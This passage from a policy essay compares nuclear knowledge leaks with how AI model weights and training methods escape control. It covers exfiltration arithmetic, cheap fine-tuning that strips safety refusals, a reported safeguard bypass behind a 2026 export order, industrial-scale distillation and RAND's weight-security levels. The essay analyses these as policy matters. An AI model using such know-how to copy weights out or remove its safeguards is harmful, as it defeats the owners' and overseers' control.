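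Pakistan was not a member of the partnership, so this was a leak rather than a departure, but it still shows how a jointly run project can lose control of its know-how. Three governments had agreed on who could share the technology, and a single employee of a subcontractor got around the agreement. Once the designs were in Pakistan, the governments had no practical way to get them back.

To turn Khan's information into a working plant, Pakistan still had to buy or make special metals and precision parts, assemble machines that could withstand their own speed, and link large numbers of them together. Iran's trouble with technicians' bare hands, which Carrigan describes, illustrates the kind of detail the drawings could leave out. Knowing the suppliers helped a good deal, because Pakistan could then buy much of what it could not yet make. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that newer nuclear states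 have sometimes had this advantage, but that even the most successful buyers, notably Iraq, needed time to learn to operate the equipment.

Enrichment gave Pakistan only the material for a bomb. China helped with the weapon itself. According to press accounts that Dennis treats with some caution, it gave Pakistan blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. If so, the gift came more than six years after Khan's return, which suggests Pakistan's own centrifuges were not yet meeting its needs. Dennis believes the gift sped up the programme very little, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the device.

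Khan later offered the technology to others, and apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, including the means to machine uranium or plutonium. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and thinks the country would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skills. Such a buyer is easier to cut off than Pakistan was, because Pakistan had trained its own people to work with the designs.

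URENCO's designs were also unusually dangerous to lose, because knowledge of enrichment helps a state escape denial of use by making its own fissile material. Enrichment is probably the shared know-how that members of a nuclear partnership would most want to recall, and Khan took a good deal of it at once.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The United States has had to recover lost weapons knowledge. Fogbank is a classified material in some American warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. Its purpose is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, wanted to make Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what happened.

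The NNSA began refurbishing the W76 in 2000 and recognised from the start that Fogbank would be one of its highest risks. Its staff had kept few records of the process when they made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. Workers had dismantled the old facilities, apart from a small pilot plant. The agency therefore planned to open a new plant in Tennessee in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, but the plant opened about a year late.

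In March 2007 the NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had nothing to assemble.

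The GAO wrote that the NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The NNSA denied this in a Q&A reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It said it had not lost the recipe, though the departure of experienced staff had complicated building a new production line. It blamed the problems on the difficulty of starting any new process for a complex material, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

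The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an agency can have a recipe, which is explicit knowledge, without having anyone who can make it work. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's commentary on a Los Alamos article about the episode, sums up the technical explanation as "It's the impurity, stupid!" An impurity that nobody had noticed might well be missing from a recipe. Poor management also caused much of the delay. The GAO noted that the plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly, and that the NNSA had stopped funding work at the pilot plant for a time. Lost knowledge therefore accounts for only part of the year and the $69 million.

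The agency owned the surviving records, had old warheads containing the material, and could call on several national laboratories, all advantages that a former partner would lack. Even so, it did not produce Fogbank successfully until the spring of 2008. Nuclear know-how needs upkeep even in the country that has had nuclear weapons longest. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) has since devoted an issue of its weapons magazine to how it preserves, protects and passes on knowledge, including changes in how it teaches weapons work.

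To the extent that the United States forgot how to make Fogbank, it forgot because it stopped making it. A former partner that kept its production lines running would have no such gap, and its engineers would get better with time. Waiting therefore helps the supplier only if something also prevents the partner from practising. Denying use can do this, because centrifuge engineers without centrifuges can't use their skill now and may have less of it in ten years.

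### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Israel and the United States have tried to set back Iran's nuclear programme by destroying its plants, so Iran is the current test of whether know-how survives such destruction. A 12-day bombing campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel also killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists. Dennis had called earlier reports of such killings a possibly "ominous extension" of efforts to slow the programme. Killing experts removes tacit knowledge, which demanding the return of documents cannot do. But the attacker has to find the experts, and whatever they have already taught others remains.

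Outsiders can see less of Iran's nuclear programme than they could before the strikes. In November 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked (IAEA, 2025). Iran has not let them into the bombed sites. The two countries struck Iran again on 28 February 2026, and that November Tehran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

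The IAEA's latest report, sent to member states on 13 November 2026, lists two large gaps in the agency's knowledge. One is a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Grossi said in 2025 that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. The agency has been unable to verify the stockpile since the June bombing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) quoted him in mid-November as saying that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

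The other gap is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that nobody from the IAEA has ever seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

These statements concern sites and uranium, which inspectors can measure, and do not establish how much expertise has survived. There are good reasons to expect that a lot of it has. Iran worked out itself why its centrifuges were breaking, and it sent many people abroad for training. According to the IAEA and Western governments, it also had an organised weapons programme until 2003, though Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful. The agency's description of the missing information as "a matter of proliferation concern" would also make little sense if nobody in Iran could still use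 the material.

Even so, Iran does not yet provide a clean test. If it produced weapons-grade uranium next year, its engineers might have rebuilt what the bombs destroyed, or the stockpile and the Isfahan plant might have survived. If it produced none, it might have lost the skill, or it might be afraid of being bombed again.

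## Model weights: what a copy gives its holder

Model weights are a finished product, whereas a nuclear weapon design is only a set of instructions. A state with the design from the Nth Country Experiment would still have needed a reactor and processing plants to produce the plutonium. Someone who obtains a weights file skips the equivalent stage, the expensive work of training, because the file already contains the results.

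An owner can also give away a copy of the weights and still have them, whereas a state that hands over plutonium has less of it. As with documents, a former partner that returns a disk of weights may have kept a copy.

### The arithmetic of copying

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights. Some of the larger models have about a trillion. One of these is Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. If each parameter takes up one byte, or eight bits, the sum is short:

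- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits
- 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds

A one-gigabit line, which many offices and some homes have, can therefore carry the whole model in about two and a quarter hours. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the time, and using half a byte cuts it to just over an hour. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. The Soviet specialists who left China in 1960 took some blueprints and left others behind, but an engineer with access to a weights file could take all of it.

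The owner could defend against this by limiting all traffic leaving its servers. At ten megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, and somebody might notice. Because text is compact, the servers could still send about 200 answers of a thousand words each every second. That would be enough for a model with a few thousand users, but not for one that serves the general public. The limit also wouldn't protect against a partner that already had the file.

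### What the holder can do, and what it still lacks

A holder that has the necessary chips can run the model immediately. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the eight chips in a standard server hold 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the trillion-byte model and some of the text it is working on. With one server, a ministry could run a private copy of the model for a modest number of users. Running it for a whole country, or running thousands of copies simultaneously as automated programmers, would take many more servers.

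People who can't afford that much hardware can shrink the model. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5. According to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*, others quickly downloaded it, compressed it and re-released it in a version that runs locally without an internet connection. Compression usually makes a model somewhat worse.

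The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Companies do this to adapt a model to their business, but it can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), written with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing those safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

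Finally, the holder can use its copy to train other models through distillation. The owner can't see or stop this, because the copy runs on the holder's own machines.

A state that wants to stay at the frontier needs more than the file, which does not include the training data, the code that ran the training, or any record of the experiments that failed. To build a better model, the holder has to find these elsewhere or work them out, although a model that is good at programming could help with some of that. The holder also does not receive the owner's later updates. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company that much of the progress now comes after a model's release, from further training and from giving it more time to reason, with new variants appearing every week or two.

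Longpre's observation is less discouraging for the holder than it first appears, because if developers can improve a model a good deal without training a new one from scratch, so can anyone else who has the weights and a competent team. A former partner with its own engineers could keep improving its copy for some time, while one without them would be left with the model as it was when the partnership ended, which would soon be outdated.

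### Whether anyone can recall released weights

Meta lost control of a set of model weights in 2023. That February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did, but people were already sharing the files over a peer-to-peer network, which has no central server to shut down. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

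The LLaMA leak is now mainly of historical interest, because developers deliberately publish the weights of much stronger models. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, counting only those on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If Alibaba deleted the originals, these versions would remain, as would every copy on a private machine.

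A developer keeps little control over a model once others hold its weights, as Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen models shows. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises the House report, says that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government could take the models away by closing an account or cancelling a contract.

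The House chairmen worry about the opposite problem, that Americans may be unable to get rid of Chinese models when they want to. They write that replacing the models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported a warning that removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the chairmen's foreword, however, the years and the billions describe what happened with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. The chairmen believe the same pattern is emerging in AI.

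Months is the more plausible figure for one company, since swapping one model for another requires no work on radio masts. Doing it across an economy would take longer, mainly because the models would be hard to find. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that somebody can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosure of where it came from. These estimates are for companies that obey the law of the country asking them to stop, and a former partner that wanted to keep a model would not help anyone look for it.

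Licences give developers some control over law-abiding users. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, told Fast Company Middle East that companies must ask for a licence to offer Meta's Llama 3 to more than 700 million users. The House report says that some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such measures affect later models or companies that a court can reach, but they would not take a file away from a government that decided to keep it. The usual claim that nobody can recall released weights therefore holds in the case that matters for a joint project.

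### How Washington withdrew two models in June 2026

Hosted access is much easier to end. The clearest case so far began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safeguards. Customers had only hosted access to both.

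Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was removing both models for all customers because it had no other way to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

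The government was concerned that hostile users might get around the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis that draws on press reports, another American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way to do this. The method gave the researchers access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write programs that exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and said that other public models could find them too. For that reason, it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

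The order's legal basis was new. Commerce often writes privately to tell American firms they need a licence for a particular sale, usually of chips or chipmaking equipment to named customers in China. This order applied to every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls unprecedented. The order also treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let it control such access. One customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order thrown out. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed to a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require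 them to (S&P Global, 2026).

These doubts did not delay the withdrawal, and the models came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of partners at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, and by 1 July, less than three weeks after the episode began, they were available again to their respective users.

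Anthropic said it would show future frontier models to the government before release so that officials could test them for weaknesses. It also promised to develop, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a common scale for rating how serious a method of bypassing safeguards is. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government thus used the withdrawal as leverage in negotiations that did not include the customers, which is hard to do with something the other side already has.

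No nuclear supplier has ever withdrawn its help as quickly. The last Soviet nuclear specialists left China more than a year after Moscow decided to withhold the prototype bomb, and the Chinese engineers they had trained remained in China. Anthropic's customers kept only the answers they had received in three days and whatever they had built with those answers.

But Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it withdrew access from everybody. A joint project would need to know in advance which users belonged to which state, so that it could cut off one member without cutting off the rest. The episode also gives prospective members a reason to distrust hosted access, because foreign customers who had done nothing wrong lost the models over a dispute between an American company and its own government. A state might therefore insist on holding a copy of the weights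 before it joined, and the other members could not then take that copy back.

Ending access also achieves less if the former user can find a substitute. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (called Zhipu in the report) could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. That earlier Anthropic model had, in the report's words, been "deemed too dangerous for general release just five months earlier". The finding doesn't show that the two models are equal overall. Still, a state that had lost access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber skills could have downloaded a model with comparable skills by that autumn.

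### Distillation as a partial copy

A user with only hosted access can still copy some of what a model does through distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones, without ever seeing the strong model's weights. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most American laboratories forbid competitors from distilling them.

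A model's users can collect more than its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A model trained on such text learns how to work through a problem as well as what to conclude. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards when DeepSeek trained its own model.

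Anthropic has published the fullest figures. The February figures come from its announcement. The first Alibaba figure comes from a letter to two senators, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes. The second comes from a September report, which The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* covers.

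| Company accused | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. At its peak, the later campaign made nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, one every 100 seconds. Google has also complained of distillation on a smaller scale. Fast Company mentions one actor that allegedly prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

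Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it also campaigns for the chip controls that it says distillation undermines, but American security agencies agree with it. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued in September, names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their development work. The agencies say that distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs, and that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable had then been public for about three months at most, including the weeks when it was switched off. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

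The number of exchanges does not measure how much ability passed from one model to the other. A distilled model picks up mainly the skills its developer asked about, and the companies in the table concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. The developer also needs a reasonably good model to start from and the chips to train it. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. It has an interest in saying so, but it is probably right, because the developer has to train a large model on all those answers. The same answers would therefore be much more useful to a state that already has a capable AI industry than to one with few chips and engineers.

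Distillation also makes hosted access harder to end than the June withdrawal suggests. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, yet the laboratories reached it through resellers who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time, and whenever Anthropic closed one, another replaced it. The June withdrawal avoided this problem because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone. If a joint project closed only a former member's accounts, that member could try to get back in through someone else's, at least if the project also sold its models to the public.

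Before leaving, a member could also spend years asking the shared model legitimate questions and storing the replies. It would not need false accounts, and the other members might not notice anything odd. They could watch for the signs that Anthropic looks for, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one narrow skill. The American agencies also advise companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their answers to make them less useful for training, but partners could hardly do that to each other without damaging the project. Longpre thinks competitors will inevitably try to extract the best parts of any new model, and that preventing this entirely may be impossible.

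### How well the laboratories guard their weights

Hosted access protects the weights only if nobody can steal them. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied this for RAND in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They found 38 distinct ways of attacking a laboratory, according to a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive is one of the co-authors. They also defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attacker it should be able to stop:

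1. Amateurs with little skill or money.
2. Professional hackers who take whatever targets are easy.
3. Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disloyal employee.
4. Routine operations by the most capable state hacking services.
5. The same services when the laboratory is one of their top priorities.

Two people familiar with the companies' security reviews told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 should keep out criminals, but it does not reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. Until these laboratories reach level 4, ending hosted access would deny their weights to a former partner with a weak hacking service, but perhaps not to one with a strong service.

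A former partner might also find the weights easier to steal than an outsider would, because its engineers may have worked on the servers and would know where the copies were. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some developers still keep copies on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects them to confine the files to data centres in future. Partners could reduce the danger by encrypting the weights or dividing them among several members, but only if they did so before the break.

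Level 5 is still a research project. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn it into a standard that companies could adopt. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. It describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known and aims for defences that "could plausibly thwart" them.

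## Training methods: how they leave through papers and people

A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a finished model. It covers the model's design, how the data is selected and cleaned, the settings that control how quickly the weights change, how the work is divided among thousands of chips, the later rounds of training, and the tests engineers use to check whether any of this is working. A former partner that keeps a weights file has the product of these choices. The weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, but not the whole recipe.

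Their study sorts algorithmic insights by the stage at which they apply. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The compute it requires grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed a model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much compute. The resulting rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter.

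Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a useful assistant. One technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as rewards for training the first model.

Other insights make a finished model cheaper or faster to run. A large model normally writes one token at a time, but it can check several in about the time it takes to write one. So in speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps the ones it accepts.

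### What makes an insight hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists for their study, which RAND published in July 2026. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten took part remotely. The specialists rated how feasible each method of stealing an insight would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a leading state with up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. The researchers also interviewed eight experts at greater length. They list only one participant under AI research, and most of the others worked in security, so the study is a better guide to how secrets get out than to which secrets matter most.

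The study describes 44 methods of attack, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching, listening to or talking to people. An attacker might draw information out of an employee in conversation, learn from a former employee, or read a researcher's screen over their shoulder. The specialists were most worried about human sources, including employees who unintentionally reveal something at a conference. They thought even an amateur could exploit former employees. If a state left a joint project, every scientist it had sent would become a former employee.

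Four properties largely determine how easily an insight leaks:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a few lines of instructions, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more people need an insight for their work, the more people can pass it on.
- **Location.** An insight may be in a code library, in a slide deck or only in somebody's memory, and a thief needs a different method for each.
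- **Visibility from outside.** A subtle training trick may leave no trace in a model's answers, but anyone who used OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024 could see that it paid to let a model think at length before answering.

How much the recipient gains also depends on whether the insight works on other models and chips, and on how long it stays useful.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong sign that the most valuable insights are also the most complicated, and so the hardest to carry off. Their example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the design behind most modern language models. Workshop participants said that an idea of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so this is a judgement about what could happen, though it is plausible. The Chinchilla rule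 is shorter still, and a visiting scientist who heard it once would remember it.

### What the strictest protection would cost

The study's main remedy is dividing up information. Its example is an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data and wants to know how another team's recipe responds to different data mixtures. At the lower levels of security, she can more or less ask. At the highest level, she does not know who works on the other team, and her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. Two members of the other team write a summary that omits the recipe itself, a security officer reviews it, and someone hands it over on a removable drive at a designated place.

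Staff at that level would work in isolated, shielded buildings. They would need government-style vetting, could not work on the most sensitive insights from home, and would face limits on travel. The benchmark also includes on-site living quarters. Nobody could belong to two of the most secret teams at once, a serious handicap for researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The specialists mostly agreed that such measures would help but would be expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the expense.

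Los Alamos had isolation, fences and travel limits, but they did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A joint AI project would have another problem, because the partner states' own scientists would work inside it. Separating teams could keep an insight from a member state only if none of that state's scientists had worked on it. The partners would therefore have to judge, while still hiring, which states might one day leave, and a state that noticed it had no one on the important teams might question why it was funding the project.

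### A method is worth less without the means to use it

An insight may improve every model its holder later trains, although, unlike a weights file, it doesn't provide a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use human feedback as their example. A company that stole the technique before publication could not have offered a chatbot the next day, but it could have made each of its later models more helpful. They conclude that some insights are strategically more valuable than any single model.

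A stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers to carry it out. In this respect it resembles a bomb design. A small state that left a joint project with many insights but few chips would be in roughly the position of China's engineers at the nine abandoned nuclear sites. Unlike them, it could sell what it knew to a state with plenty of chips, or use it to improve an open-weight model, since post-training techniques often need little compute.

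### Papers

Developers have published many of their best methods. Almost all of the RAND study's examples of important insights, including the three techniques described above, come from published papers. Nobody can recall a published method, but a departing partner also gains no advantage by remembering it, so recall matters only for the methods that developers keep secret.

That part varies by company. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing competition and safety. Chinese developers of open-weight models have since been much more forthcoming. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, from December 2024, describes the model's architecture, the schedule of training settings and a way of doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which saves memory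 and time. It also gives the cost of the final training run:

- 2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

According to the report, this figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two numbers measure different things, because the hardware lasts for years and serves many projects. Still, the gap gives some idea of how much work a company may do before it knows which run to launch. Readers of the report see mainly the choices DeepSeek kept. DeepSeek did not publish its training data either, though it said it had raised the share of mathematics and programming.

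Some papers mention failures. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, its reasoning model, describes two approaches that did not work. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 explains how to prevent a common instability, in which certain values inside the model grow too large and training goes off course. The remedy, which an engineer elsewhere could copy in an afternoon, is to scale down the weights responsible whenever those values pass a set limit. Moonshot reported that it then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in the error.

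The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, goes further with its Olmo models and releases the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights. Its models have not been at the frontier, but a team that works through the release can learn how to run the whole process. A state with enough chips can therefore find a competent training method in the open literature, though not the latest one. That is a better starting point than Livermore's three physicists had in 1964, because they could read about the science but had never seen complete instructions for a bomb.

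### People who change jobs

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a US court, accusing it of taking trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the claim in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Two engineers had moved xAI source code to their own devices, but Lin found no indication that OpenAI had told or encouraged them to do it (Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*).

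xAI tried again, with a claim about one job interview. Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, had worked on the post-training of xAI's model Grok 4. OpenAI asked him, as it typically asks candidates, to give a presentation on a past project. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* lists what xAI said was in his slides: details of its training recipes, the sources of problems in post-training, and which methods had given the best results. This is just the kind of knowledge that published papers tend to leave out.

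In June 2026 Lin dismissed the claim and did not let xAI amend it again. She held that asking a candidate about previous work is routine in hiring and does not amount to asking for secrets. It was unclear how much detail Li had gone into, or whether he had shown the slides. Even if he had disclosed secrets and OpenAI had known it, xAI would have lost, because it alleged only that OpenAI had listened. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the 2016 federal law on which xAI relied, a company is liable only if it acquires, discloses or uses a secret, and Lin read "acquire" as requiring active conduct.

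Under the ruling, an employer can hear about a rival's training methods from a candidate without becoming liable for that alone. The ruling does not establish that any secret changed hands. In a separate case, however, the court issued a temporary restraining order against Li after finding that xAI's claim was likely to succeed, according to *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden.

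In the other case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and downloaded it to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023 (VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). The pages described Google's AI chips and the software it uses to train large models in its data centres, so they were more about training infrastructure than training methods.

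A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft convictions stand. Ding is appealing. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it was still enough to get the material out of Google over most of a year.

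It is less clear whether anybody gained from the theft. Prosecutors said Ding had told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer told the jury that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them" (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). A conviction for theft does not show whether he did. A start-up with 2,000 pages about Google's data centres would still have needed the money, chips and engineers to build one.

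### What a court can order returned

Courts have considerable power over files. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, they can forbid someone to use or disclose a secret, order steps to protect it, award damages and, in extraordinary circumstances, have the material seized before the other side knows about the case. These powers could reach Ding's computer or the source code on an engineer's laptop, but they do not guarantee that no other copy exists. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says of Google's documents that "the material is still gone regardless of which statute applies".

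A court cannot make an engineer forget what they know, and the Act does not allow it to stop them from taking a new job. Any conditions the court places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, also voids agreements not to work for a competitor. In a 2020 case that Apple won as the defendant, a California appeal court held that suing a former employee for using their own knowledge at a new job would amount to imposing such an agreement after the fact (Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

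In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, alleging that a former engineer had kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files, and that OpenAI's hardware chief had asked candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews. The allegations concern hardware, but they could be backed by evidence of a kind xAI lacked, because downloads and missing parts leave traces that most conversations don't.

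Even a clear order not to use a training method would be hard to enforce. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could have proved that a particular file or method had shaped anything inside a rival's model. An inspector who suspects a centrifuge copies a stolen design can measure the rotor. Someone with only hosted access to a model can query it, but the answers may reveal nothing about how its developer scheduled the training. Another team could also have thought of the same method independently.

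All of this assumes that the court can reach the defendant. Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, told the *New York Times* that it would be very challenging for an American court to deal with distillation, because so much of it happens abroad. A state that had left a joint project would be even harder to sue. Washington has already used other means against Ding's associates. In October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities, including the company he founded and an investment firm, and barred Americans from buying significant stakes in them. The sanctions do not recover any documents, but they may make it harder to raise money to use what the documents contain, so they are a mild form of denial of use.

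### How much of the craft is tacit

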